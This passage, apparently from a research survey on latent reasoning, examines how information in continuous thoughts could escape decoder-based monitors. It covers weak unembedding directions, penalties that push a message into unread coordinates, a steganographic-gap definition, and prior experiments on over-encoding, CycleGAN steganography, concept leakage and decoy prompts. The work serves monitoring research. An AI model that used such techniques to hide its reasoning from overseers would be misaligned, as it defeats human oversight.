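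These exceptions cover only a few dimensions out of thousands. What matters more is that the table responds to some directions far more strongly than to others. The singular value decomposition makes this precise by writing the table as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top .$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the hidden state, each $a_i$ is a pattern of score changes with length one, and the strength $\sigma_i$ is how far the list of scores moves when the state moves one unit along $v_i$. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the smallest GPT-2 model, whose table turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. They found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the strengths drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions have almost no direct effect on any score. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark", which is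 about 205 directions in a 4,096-dimensional model.

### Keeping only the top word

A decoder-based monitor will usually get only the top word or a few top words, rather than all 32,000 scores to many decimal places. This discards far more information than the weak directions do.

In a small example, the state has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three words. The row for "fix" is $(1, 0)$, the row for "test" is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and the row for "rig" is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Any change to the state changes at least one word's score, so no direction is invisible. But the states $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ both decode to "fix" with a probability of 88%. A later layer that reads the second coordinate can distinguish them, so that coordinate can carry one bit past a monitor that receives only the top word. A monitor that also receives the runner-up could distinguish them too, because the runner-up is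 "test" in the first state and "rig" in the second, each with a probability of 10%.

If we shrink the two entries of 0.87 to 0.001, the second coordinate becomes a weakly read direction. "Fix" gets 90.9% for both states. The other two words get 4.53% and 4.52%, and the hidden bit determines which gets more. Rounded to one decimal place, all three probabilities are the same for both states.

In general, the top word is $t$ whenever $(w_t - w_j)\cdot h > 0$ for every other word $j$. These conditions are inequalities, so a state that satisfies them can move at least slightly in all $d$ dimensions without changing the word. How far it can move depends on the size of the top word's lead. Even a monitor that records the exact probabilities of the top ten words imposes only ten equations, which leaves at least 4,086 of 4,096 dimensions free. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*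 (2026) similarly finds that the scores of four answer words in a multiple-choice question depend on at most four dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095 in the models it covers.

The decoded word needs very little of the state. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give any word the highest score, however large the vocabulary. The remaining content may be harmless. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a state may represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which is right, and that decoding to one word discards this information.

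### What models do with weakly read directions

Directions that the text decoder reads only weakly still matter because later layers use them. Cancedda found that they mainly let attention heads that have no useful function at that point direct their attention to the first token, where it does no harm. He had suspected that models might use these directions to keep track of long-range information without affecting the next word.

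In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token unchanged and found that the original suspicion was partly right. They gave Qwen3-8B strings of random tokens that repeat halfway through, which the model normally copies almost perfectly, and swapped the dark parts of its hidden states between strings. Swapping them in early and middle layers reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. Swapping other directions, chosen to damage ordinary text prediction equally, left copying largely intact.

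They also gave the model passages that contradict well-known facts. When they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a text in four later layers, the model preferred the passage's answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. Its recall of facts without a passage hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the passage's answer fell less, from 83% to 65%. So ordinary training, with no monitor to evade, already puts useful information where the output table barely registers it.

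Those experiments concern intermediate layers, while Coconut feeds back the state from the last layer, where a direction with little effect on the scores can still have a large effect on the decoded word. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten open-weight models by replacing the weakest 5% of the final state with its average. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This is because the distance between two lists of scores counts every token equally, while a prediction depends on a few plausible ones. If "cup" and "glass" are almost tied, a tiny change in the difference between their scores reverses their order, and the weakest directions carry a large share of such differences. The replacement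 changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of documents, so a direction that has no effect on the decoded word in one context may change it in another.

GPT-2, which Hao and colleagues used for Coconut, also uses the decoder's table for its input embeddings. When $\sigma_i$ is small, the rows of the table hardly differ along $v_i$, so training on those embeddings did little to make the first layer respond to differences in that direction. In the one-bit example, this corresponds to a small starting value of $b$, the receiver's sensitivity to the message. A count of dimensions therefore probably overstates how many directions the decoder misses but later layers already use.

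Weakly read directions can also affect the output indirectly. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the final layer that write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks all the scores together. The model becomes less confident but ranks the words almost as before. A decoder would show this change only if it printed probabilities.

### A penalty that reads only part of the vector

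Suppose that training combines success at a task with a penalty $P$ computed from a fixed readout $R$ of the thought:

$$L(h) = L_{\text{task}}(h) + \lambda P(Rh), \qquad \nabla_h L = \nabla_h L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R^\top \nabla P .$$

The penalty's part of the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $R$, so it has no component in directions perpendicular to all of them, and usually only a small one in directions that $R$ reads weakly. In the perpendicular directions, which $R$ doesn't read at all, only the task's part of the gradient shapes the thought.

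The one-bit example shows what can follow. Let the message have two coordinates, $a_1 s$ and $a_2 s$, which the receiver weights by $b_1$ and $b_2$, and let the penalty read only the first:

$$L = \tfrac12(1 - a_1b_1 - a_2b_2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}a_1^2 .$$

Suppose a model starts out communicating openly, with $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. Let $b_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, with the receiver held fixed for simplicity. At first the task is solved and the gradient for $a_2$ is zero, so the penalty reduces $a_1$ without pushing anything into the unread coordinate. Within a few dozen steps of size 0.1, the receiver's guess shrinks to about half its correct size. Any change that would restore it, including a larger $a_2$, now lowers the task loss.

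Training can settle only where the gradient for $a_2$, which is $-b_2(1 - a_1b_1 - a_2b_2)$, reaches zero. Unless $b_2 = 0$, the error must then be zero as well. Only the penalty still acts on $a_1$ at that point, so $a_1$ must also be zero, and the whole message has moved to the unpenalized coordinate. As with a single coordinate, whether and how fast this happens depends on how strongly the receiver already responds. With $b_2 = 1$, the remaining error halves every 18 steps. With $b_2 = 0.1$, it halves about every 1,400 steps. With $b_2 = 0$, the message never moves, and the guess stays at half its correct size.

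A real network can't adjust each coordinate separately, because the same weights produce every thought. If the task can be done without the penalised content, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to stop computing that content, which is what the developer wanted. The algebra shows that the penalty leaves a way to keep the information, but not that training will lead to this outcome.

Information survived this kind of pressure in an older experiment. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers to produce representations from which a second network, the adversary, could not predict the demographic group of the text's author. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better than chance. The adversary kept learning during training,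 so it should have been harder to evade than a fixed readout. If a monitor finds nothing after training has optimised against it, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Random directions and real ones

A model could probably avoid the directions that a monitor reads and lose very little of a randomly oriented message. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so they are nearly at right angles. The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along a given direction. Removing one direction therefore takes away about $1/4096$, or 0.02%, of a random vector's squared length. If a monitor reads 100 directions, removing them all takes away about $100/4096$, or 2.4%, which shortens the vector by only 1.2%.

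Real hidden states are far from random. Training shapes the states, the output table and the later layers together, so they share preferred directions. Embeddings and hidden states also tend to cluster around a few directions, which researchers call anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this finding to word embeddings in 2018 and measures it in six recent models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

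*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shows how far off the random estimate can be. In some of its 21 models, at the layer it examined most closely, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation between hidden states, whether the states had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Two random directions out of 4,096 would account for 0.05%. Removing two directions can therefore remove nearly all the variation but not necessarily the information, since the language of the text was still recoverable from outside the dominant directions. This makes the share of a vector's length that a monitor reads a poor guide to how much of the vector's information it reads.

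The random estimate can err either way. A message may lie along directions that the decoder reads well, since the model learned its representations while learning to predict words, or it may lie mostly along directions that the decoder reads poorly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier work in which the weakly read directions held a substantial part of the hidden state's length. Only measurements on the model in question can show which case applies.

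### Hidden from whom

Information in a continuous thought is hidden only relative to a particular reader. If a later layer uses the information, a copy of that layer can extract it, and much simpler readers often can too. Kuleshova and colleagues measure how much a model relies on its source text by calculating the fraction of the hidden state's length that lies in the dark directions, which takes one projection. In six models, this measure combined with a second score detected unsupported claims as well as or better than most existing methods.

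Ordinary information theory doesn't capture this, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted enemy messages encrypted with a breakable cipher. In the usual sense, they contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers, as how much seeing the message improves the best prediction any reader in the family can make. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that restricting the family to linear readers can make information disappear if a representation encodes it in a highly nonlinear way.

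*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* builds its definition on this idea. Let $Z$ be a message, $X$ whatever else the reader sees, and $Y$ the fact that the reader has to get right. A utility function $u$, such as accuracy, scores the reader's output. The usable information in $Z$ is the gain in the best achievable average score:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = \sup_{r \in \mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(Y, r(X,Z))\big] - \sup_{r \in \mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(Y, r(X))\big].$$

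The receiver is an agent that can use the hidden content. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The difference between them is the steganographic gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}}(Z) = I_{\text{rec}}(Z \to Y \mid X) - I_{\text{sen}}(Z \to Y \mid X).$$

A message counts as steganographic when this is positive. The classical definition depends on whether messages with hidden content are statistically distinguishable from messages without it, so it requires a sample of innocent messages. The new definition needs no such sample, which is an advantage for continuous thoughts because nobody knows what a vector without hidden content looks like.

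In the three-word example with the weakly read coordinate, let $Y$ be the hidden bit and let the receiver be a later layer that reads the second coordinate. Without the thought, any reader is right half the time. With the thought, the receiver is always right, which is a gain of 50 percentage points, so the gap depends only on the sentinel.

| What the sentinel reads | Its accuracy on the hidden bit | Steganographic gap |
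|---|---|---|
| The top word | 50% | 50 points |
| All three probabilities, to one decimal place of a per cent | 50% | 50 points |
| All three probabilities, at full precision | 100% | 0 |
| The vector itself, with a linear probe | 100% | 0 |

The paper's experiments use text, and there too the gap depends on the reader. One model had learned to track coin flips using four code words, two for heads and two for tails. A sentinel that could decode none of them missed 92% of the usable information in the model's reasoning, while one that could decode half of them missed 29%.

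The gap also depends on the question. A letter-substitution cipher that leaves digits unchanged hid almost nothing from a sentinel trying to answer the original problem, but it hid a great deal from one looking for remarks that the model was being tested. An auditor who asks about the wrong fact can therefore find no gap even when the message hides something. An auditor can also miss hidden content that becomes useful only when combined with a fact the audit left out, or only after the audit has ended. The paper proves that for any finite list of audit questions, some hidden message can go undetected. Such a message must be irrelevant to every question on the list, so each added question leaves fewer of them.

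A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. In one of the paper's examples, the message is the true answer, 0 or 1, plus random noise. A receiver that applies a sensible threshold is right 69% of the time, and a sentinel too weak to learn the threshold is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, even though the message uses no secret code.

A decoder-based monitor is a weak sentinel in this sense because it recovers only part of the information available to the later layers. Its gap measures how much it fails to recover, which bears on whether information is easier to hide in continuous thoughts. The paper's suggestion to compare several sentinels is more useful for judging whether such hiding actually occurs. A gap that persists as the sentinels get more capable is better evidence of steganography than one that a simple probe closes.

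## Small-scale experiments on learned signals

By 2016, eight years before Coconut, researchers were comparing messages learned by gradient with messages learned by trial and error. Their networks were small and trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained knowledge of English to favour plain words. These experiments therefore test steps 1 and 2 of the argument more cleanly than a language model could, but they don't show how strongly such knowledge would keep a real model's text readable. Other small experiments, on images and short prompts, are relevant to step 3 because they compare the information a continuous channel carries with what its label or decoded words suggest.

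### Prisoners and digits

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) came closest to a direct test in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small neural networks, called agents, to play cooperative games in which each agent needs information that only another agent receives. The agents share the reward and are given no code for communicating, so they have to develop one.

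One training method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as an action like any other. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Training then corrects the estimate for the action taken. No gradient passes from one agent to another, so the reward is the sender's only feedback on whether a message was useful.

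The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), uses real-valued messages during training and feeds them directly from the sender's output into the receiver's input. Backpropagation carries the receiver's error back through each message into the sender. After training, DIAL rounds every message to 0 or 1, so agents trained by either method exchange bits.

The first game is an old riddle about prisoners. Each day the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, can flip it, and can announce that everyone has now visited the room. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for silence. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, a single agent has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible strategies.

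With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. DIAL got there much faster when the agents shared one set of weights. Its agents learned to use the switch from the third day on to record whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights performed best, and RIAL without shared weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL without shared weights performed about as well as RIAL, so DIAL's lead depended largely on sharing weights as well as passing gradients.

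Sharing weights helps because the sender and receiver are then copies of one network and don't have to arrive at matching codes independently. A language model that leaves information for its own later steps always has this advantage, whether it uses text or vectors, so the results with shared weights are the relevant ones here.

The difference between the methods was clearer in two games with handwritten digits. In one game, two agents each see a digit in red or green, send each other one bit, and then choose between two actions. The bit can usefully encode either the digit's colour or its parity, and encoding parity earns twice as much reward. DIAL with shared weights found this better code, while RIAL switched among poor ones. In the other game, each agent sends one bit per step for five steps and then must name the digit the other agent saw. Four of the bits arrive in time, which allows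 16 combinations for ten digits. RIAL failed to learn this game. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, even though the only reward came at the end and the training signal had to travel back through several messages.

### Why the sender's error cancels

An appendix by Foerster and colleagues explains RIAL's difficulty with a game even simpler than these. The sender sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends a message $m$. The receiver sees the message and a random bit of its own, $s_2$, and chooses action $a$, which is 0 or 1. The reward is

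$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a},$$

which is $+1$ when the three numbers add up to an even number and $-1$ otherwise. The receiver can't choose well without knowing $s_1$.

Suppose the receiver still acts at random. Whatever the sender sends, half the combinations of $s_2$ and $a$ give $+1$ and half give $-1$, so both messages have an average reward of zero. If the sender's network already estimates zero for both, its average error is

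$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Q(s_1,m)] = Q(s_1,m) - \mathbb{E}[r] = 0 - 0 .$$

Individual games still produce errors of $+1$ and $-1$, but these are noise and on average don't push the sender toward either message.

In DIAL, the sender's update is the receiver's error multiplied by the slope of the receiver's reward estimate with respect to the message. Suppose $s_1 = 0$ and the estimate happens to rise by 0.1 per unit of message when $s_2 + a$ is even and fall by 0.1 when it is odd. In the even case the reward is $+1$ and the product is $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. In the odd case the reward is $-1$ and the product is $-1 \times -0.1 = 0.1$. The products have the same sign, so they don't cancel and the message moves up. With $s_1 = 1$, both products are $-0.1$ and the message moves down. The sender now sends different numbers for the two values of its bit, which is the beginning of a code.

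This result depends on the slopes. If the estimate rose by 0.1 in both cases, the products would be $0.1$ and $-0.1$, and DIAL's average update would be zero too. As in the earlier one-bit derivation, the gradient can only amplify a useful sensitivity that the receiver already has. But here only the receiver's reward estimates need to have that sensitivity, and they can respond slightly to a message well before the receiver's actions change. RIAL's sender has nothing to learn from until those actions change.

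### Q-learning, rounding and noise

RIAL is an imperfect stand-in for reinforcement learning on text. Today's reasoning models learn mostly through score-function estimators, whereas RIAL uses Q-learning, which first has to learn accurate estimates of reward. This is especially hard when the other agents keep changing. Foerster and colleagues had to turn off experience replay, a standard part of deep Q-learning that reuses old games, because games played with an earlier version of a partner were misleading. Some of RIAL's failures may therefore come from Q-learning rather than from learning by reward in general.

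Because DIAL's messages are rounded after training, its agents then send the same kind of message as RIAL's. DIAL's advantage therefore comes from the learning signal, not from a higher-capacity channel during use. This supports step 1 only in the qualified form that the theory suggested, in which the training method matters more than whether the messages are discrete.

Rounding works only because DIAL adds noise to each message during training and then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Without noise, agents in the prisoner game learned to send values near the middle of the range, which rounding distorts. Adding noise split the values into two groups. Foerster and colleagues describe the noise as essential for successful training.

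Foerster and colleagues' tests with less noise are the part of their paper most relevant to step 5, which requires something in training to favour unread information. They shortened the second digit game so that only one bit could arrive in time, although there were still ten digits to tell apart. With weak noise, the agents fitted more than one bit into the number they sent, which the researchers call over-encoding. Rounding the messages afterwards cut performance to about 70% of its level during training. When the game was long enough for four bits to arrive, rounding did no harm. A monitor that read each message as a 0 or a 1 would have missed the extra information. The agents learned to send it because doing so increased their reward, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything.

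A later experiment showed that DIAL could improve a message only after the agents had found a place to send it from. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a sender knows which of two exits is correct but can pass this on only from a phone booth somewhere in a maze. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. Agents trained with standard methods never found the booth and ended up guessing. The researchers then added a bonus for being in places where the sender's actions change what the receiver observes. With both the bonus and DIAL, the agents learned to use the booth and did far better than chance, but removing either one brought them back to guessing. A latent reasoning model doesn't have to find a channel, since its architecture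 passes every thought on automatically.

### REINFORCE against Gumbel-softmax

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) compared two learning signals for training a sender of discrete messages, a comparison missing from the RIAL experiments. The sender network received a photograph and produced a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 that had no meaning at the start. The receiver network received the message and had to pick out the photograph from among 128. The receiver always learned by ordinary backpropagation, while the sender learned with either REINFORCE, the basic score-function estimator, or a straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. The messages were discrete in both cases, during training and afterwards, so only the sender's learning signal differed.

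REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates as Gumbel-softmax, and its codes were generally less successful. This ratio isn't comparable to the 99 to 1 in the one-bit example, because each update here averages over 128 photographs, which removes much of the noise. Gumbel-softmax learned in fewer updates when messages were longer, which surprised Havrylov and Titov because a longer message has far more possible forms. REINFORCE showed no clear trend with length, but it did better than Gumbel-softmax when the message was a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov speculate that an unbiased gradient matters more than a less noisy one when the task is this easy.

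Because the straight-through gradient is biased, *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) also checked its direction. After 400 updates, it was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time, which is enough for steady progress. The comparison also seems fair to REINFORCE, which got a baseline and a search for the best learning rate, while the Gumbel-softmax version kept a default rate. The paper was accepted at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. On its NIPS review page, one reviewer thought the reinforcement-learning experiments seemed exhaustive but asked for weaker claims about how language-like the code was.

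Havrylov and Titov also report something close to over-encoding. When they used Gumbel-softmax's smooth mixtures of symbols in the forward pass, the sender could put much more information into a message. Switching to real symbols at test time lowered the success rate by up to 20%. They attribute this partly to the receiver, a recurrent network, behaving differently on inputs unlike its training inputs, so the drop doesn't measure only the loss of the extra information.

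They also tried to make the code look like English by penalising messages that a language model trained on image captions found improbable. The success rate fell from 95.65% to 52.51%, the same as for a receiver that learned from human captions. As they point out, the penalty only affects which words appear together, so "red" could still stand for blue. A gradient-trained code can therefore be discrete, resemble English statistically and still mislead anyone who reads it as English. Pretraining protects a language model's text better than this penalty would, because the model that reads the text also learned what the words mean.

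The software toolkit *EGG a toolkit for research on Emergence of lanGuage in Games* supports both Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE, and describes both as widely adopted. REINFORCE is slower, but networks trained with it still learn new codes, at least when they play hundreds of thousands of games that each take little compute.

### A map with a photograph inside

In image generation, gradient training produced a message that nobody was looking for. CycleGAN is a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. One network, $F$, turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Each kind of image has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real examples from generated ones, which pushes the output to look real. A second part of the loss pushes $G(F(x))$ to be close to $x$, so that a photograph turned into a map and back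 is nearly unchanged.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and noticed that it reconstructed photographs too accurately from the maps it had generated. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the reconstructed photograph reproduced every dot. When they increased the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern that real maps lack in areas that had looked uniform.

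Several tests confirmed that this pattern carried the photograph:

- Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, did little harm, so the visible content of the map mattered much less to $G$ than the fine pattern.
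- They edited a tree into the photograph at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map gave a reconstruction with both trees.

The training objective favoured hiding information, although it didn't explicitly reward it. Many different photographs correspond to one map, so a map without a hidden signal can't contain enough information to restore the photograph. The round-trip loss requires that information, while the discriminator penalises any visible trace of it. A faint signal satisfies both. This is the situation in step 5 where a reader's verdict is used in training. The discriminator had access to every pixel and kept learning throughout, which makes it a stronger reader than a fixed text decoder, but it still didn't prevent the hidden signal.

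The receiver, $G$, also adapted. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to alter an arbitrary map until $G$ turned it into a photograph of their choice, and found that the alteration needed shrank as CycleGAN's training went on. $G$ became more sensitive to faint signals because $F$ was sending them, which corresponds to $b$ growing in the one-bit example. Training a latent reasoning model also adjusts its sender and receiver together.

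They suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that the network wouldn't have to hide it in the picture. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead added a filter to CycleGAN that removes fine detail from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. This suppressed the hidden signal and improved a second network trained on the images to outline nuclei. The fix relies on knowing that the message lies in fine detail, and a continuous thought has no obvious equivalent of fine detail. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes schemes that use CycleGAN to hide messages on purpose.

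### Concept scores that carry the answer

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier designed for people to check. One network scores a picture from 0 to 1 on each of a list of concepts, such as "black wings". A second network predicts the species from those scores alone. Each score has an intended meaning, much like a continuous thought with a text decoder. Researchers can also round the scores to 0 or 1 before passing them on, to compare continuous (soft) and discrete (hard) versions of the same channel.

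*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one network scores handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network uses those scores to predict whether the digit is odd or even. The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts is always 0 and a classifier given these values could only guess. Given the first network's soft scores instead, the second network was right 69% of the time.

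The first network had finished training before the second one began, so it received no gradient from the odd-or-even task. Its scores still carried some information about whether a digit was odd or even, because the probability of being a four depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and this distance varies systematically with the digit's shape. The amount of information was small, since 69% accuracy on two equally common classes requires only about 0.11 bits. A continuous value can therefore carry unlabelled information that a later network learns to use, even without any training pressure on the sender to include it.

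Training both parts together leaked more information. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. They gave the bottleneck only two of the concepts. Someone who knows just those two can be certain of the label when they agree and has to guess when they differ, which gives 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, and each of its two scores contained information about the missing concept. Adding a third, unlabelled score to hold that information didn't reliably help, because the new score often didn't match the missing concept.

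Rounding reduced the leak without removing it. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a meaningless "concept". They then trained networks to tell odd from even digits using only these concepts:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
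| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred meaningless bits still support 78% accuracy, because together they say roughly where an image lies. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak. For measuring the excess in soft scores, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ beyond what the hard concepts $c$ already give:

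$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how joint training makes use of this room. Suppose the concepts "fur" and "tail" apply equally to cats and dogs. The first network can score "fur" slightly higher for a cat and "tail" slightly higher for a dog. The concept scores get slightly worse, the species prediction gets much better, and the total loss falls. They compared soft and hard models on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts and different weights on the concept part of the loss:

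| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, parts trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Lowering the concept weight from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by more than seven points but didn't change concept accuracy, so checking concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the leak. At a weight of 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still named 82% of the birds. Havasi and colleagues exposed the leak by replacing the scores of jointly trained soft models with the true concepts. This intervention lowered species accuracy because it erased whatever else the scores contained.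 The soft models also used a simpler second network than the hard models, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much information rounding removes.

The loss rewarded correct labels and, separately, scores that matched their official meaning, but it never rewarded concealment. The leak was a compromise between those two goals, and it wasn't necessary for accuracy. The last model in the table passes on only hard concepts, yet its accuracy nearly matched that of the best soft model. It predicts each concept based on those before it, which lets it represent the fact that some combinations never occur.

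Another result from Havasi and colleagues counts against a strong version of step 1. When they withheld some concepts, they gave the hard model up to 100 extra unlabelled bits and trained those bits with REINFORCE. The model learned to use them well enough to match the soft joint model. This added only about 6% to the approximate training time on the bird data, but more than doubled it on a second dataset of hospital records. So a score-function estimator can fill a discrete channel with unlabelled information with an acceptable increase in training time, given the right conditions. The conditions here were favourable because every example had a known label, the reward was the probability given to that label rather than just whether the answer was right, and there was no long sequence of other choices to add noise.

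Later work has disputed how much leakage matters. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that training the two parts separately on hard concepts, an early remedy, lowers performance because the parts can't pass information to each other during training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is. In the paper, a bird classifier given 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model that doesn't leak, and its concept scores were almost as accurate.

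He also shows that leaky models can respond well when someone fills in the true concepts. His classifier did, because he had added a term to the loss that trains the model to name the right species after such a correction. In another experiment, he applied this term to an ordinary network that had never been trained to predict concepts, and 22 chosen neurons came to track the 22 concepts fairly well. Gradients can thus move information to a place where people can find it, if the objective rewards that. But the 500 extra activations still have no assigned meaning, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concept scores only partly explain such a model's decisions. He argues that this is unavoidable when the list of concepts is incomplete. That may be acceptable for an image classifier, but it is a problem for a monitor looking for a plan to rig the tests, because the plan could be in the unexplained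 part.

### Prompts that decode to something else

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to using a text decoder on a continuous thought. The experiment uses continuous prompts, which replace a written instruction with a short series of vectors placed before the input. Gradient training adjusts these vectors and leaves the language model unchanged. To interpret a prompt, one can match each vector to the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

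Khashabi and colleagues asked whether a prompt could do one job and decode to the description of another. They used GPT-2 models, mostly the version with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. As decoys they collected 62 unrelated texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences. For each decoy they trained a prompt $p$ to minimise

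$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e \rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the real task, $e$ holds the embeddings of the decoy's words, $L$ is the number of words and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the prompt has to stay near the decoy. Training started at the decoy itself.

On film reviews, average accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for prompts without the decoy penalty, and the decoded words overlapped with the decoy by 98%. The worst result was on sorting questions by type, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap was 86%. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy while decoding, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews while decoding to a line of computer code. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% whether the decoy correctly described the real task or was irrelevant to it.

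Prompts of only four vectors that kept their accuracy overlapped with the decoy by less than 60%, but the match was nearly perfect with 14 or more. Matching the decoy also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On film reviews, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues optimised for the mismatch by using a penalty that pulled each prompt towards a false description. The experiment is therefore evidence that such mismatches are easy to produce, but it provides little evidence about whether they occur when nobody optimises for them. Khashabi and colleagues also mention that prompts trained without a decoy tend to decode to seemingly irrelevant words. That makes the decoded text uninformative by default, but an analyst would at least notice that it made no sense. They worry more about a supplier who deliberately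 shows customers an innocent decoding of a prompt that, for example, ranks job applicants unfairly.

The result also eases the earlier doubt about whether GPT-2's first layer responds to anything its decoder misses. The prompts worked in a frozen GPT-2, which could not adapt to them, so the model already responds to differences between vectors that decode to the same word. Khashabi and colleagues suggest this happens because a prompt enters below all the layers, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. Coconut's thoughts also enter below all the layers when they are fed back in.

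However, a continuous thought is harder to shape than a prompt. Training can set every number in a prompt directly, and the prompt then stays the same for every input. A latent reasoning model has to compute new thoughts for each problem, using the same weights it uses for everything else, so it may never learn to produce a message that gradient descent could put directly into a prompt.

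## Experiments on hidden codes in text trained by reinforcement

According to step 1 of the argument, reward can strengthen a code in text only after a model has produced something like it by chance. The games with prisoners and photographs gave this qualified support, but the networks that played them started without any language. A pretrained language model tends to use words in their ordinary meanings, so new codes should rarely appear in its samples. But it has also learned many associations between words, and a code could be built from these.

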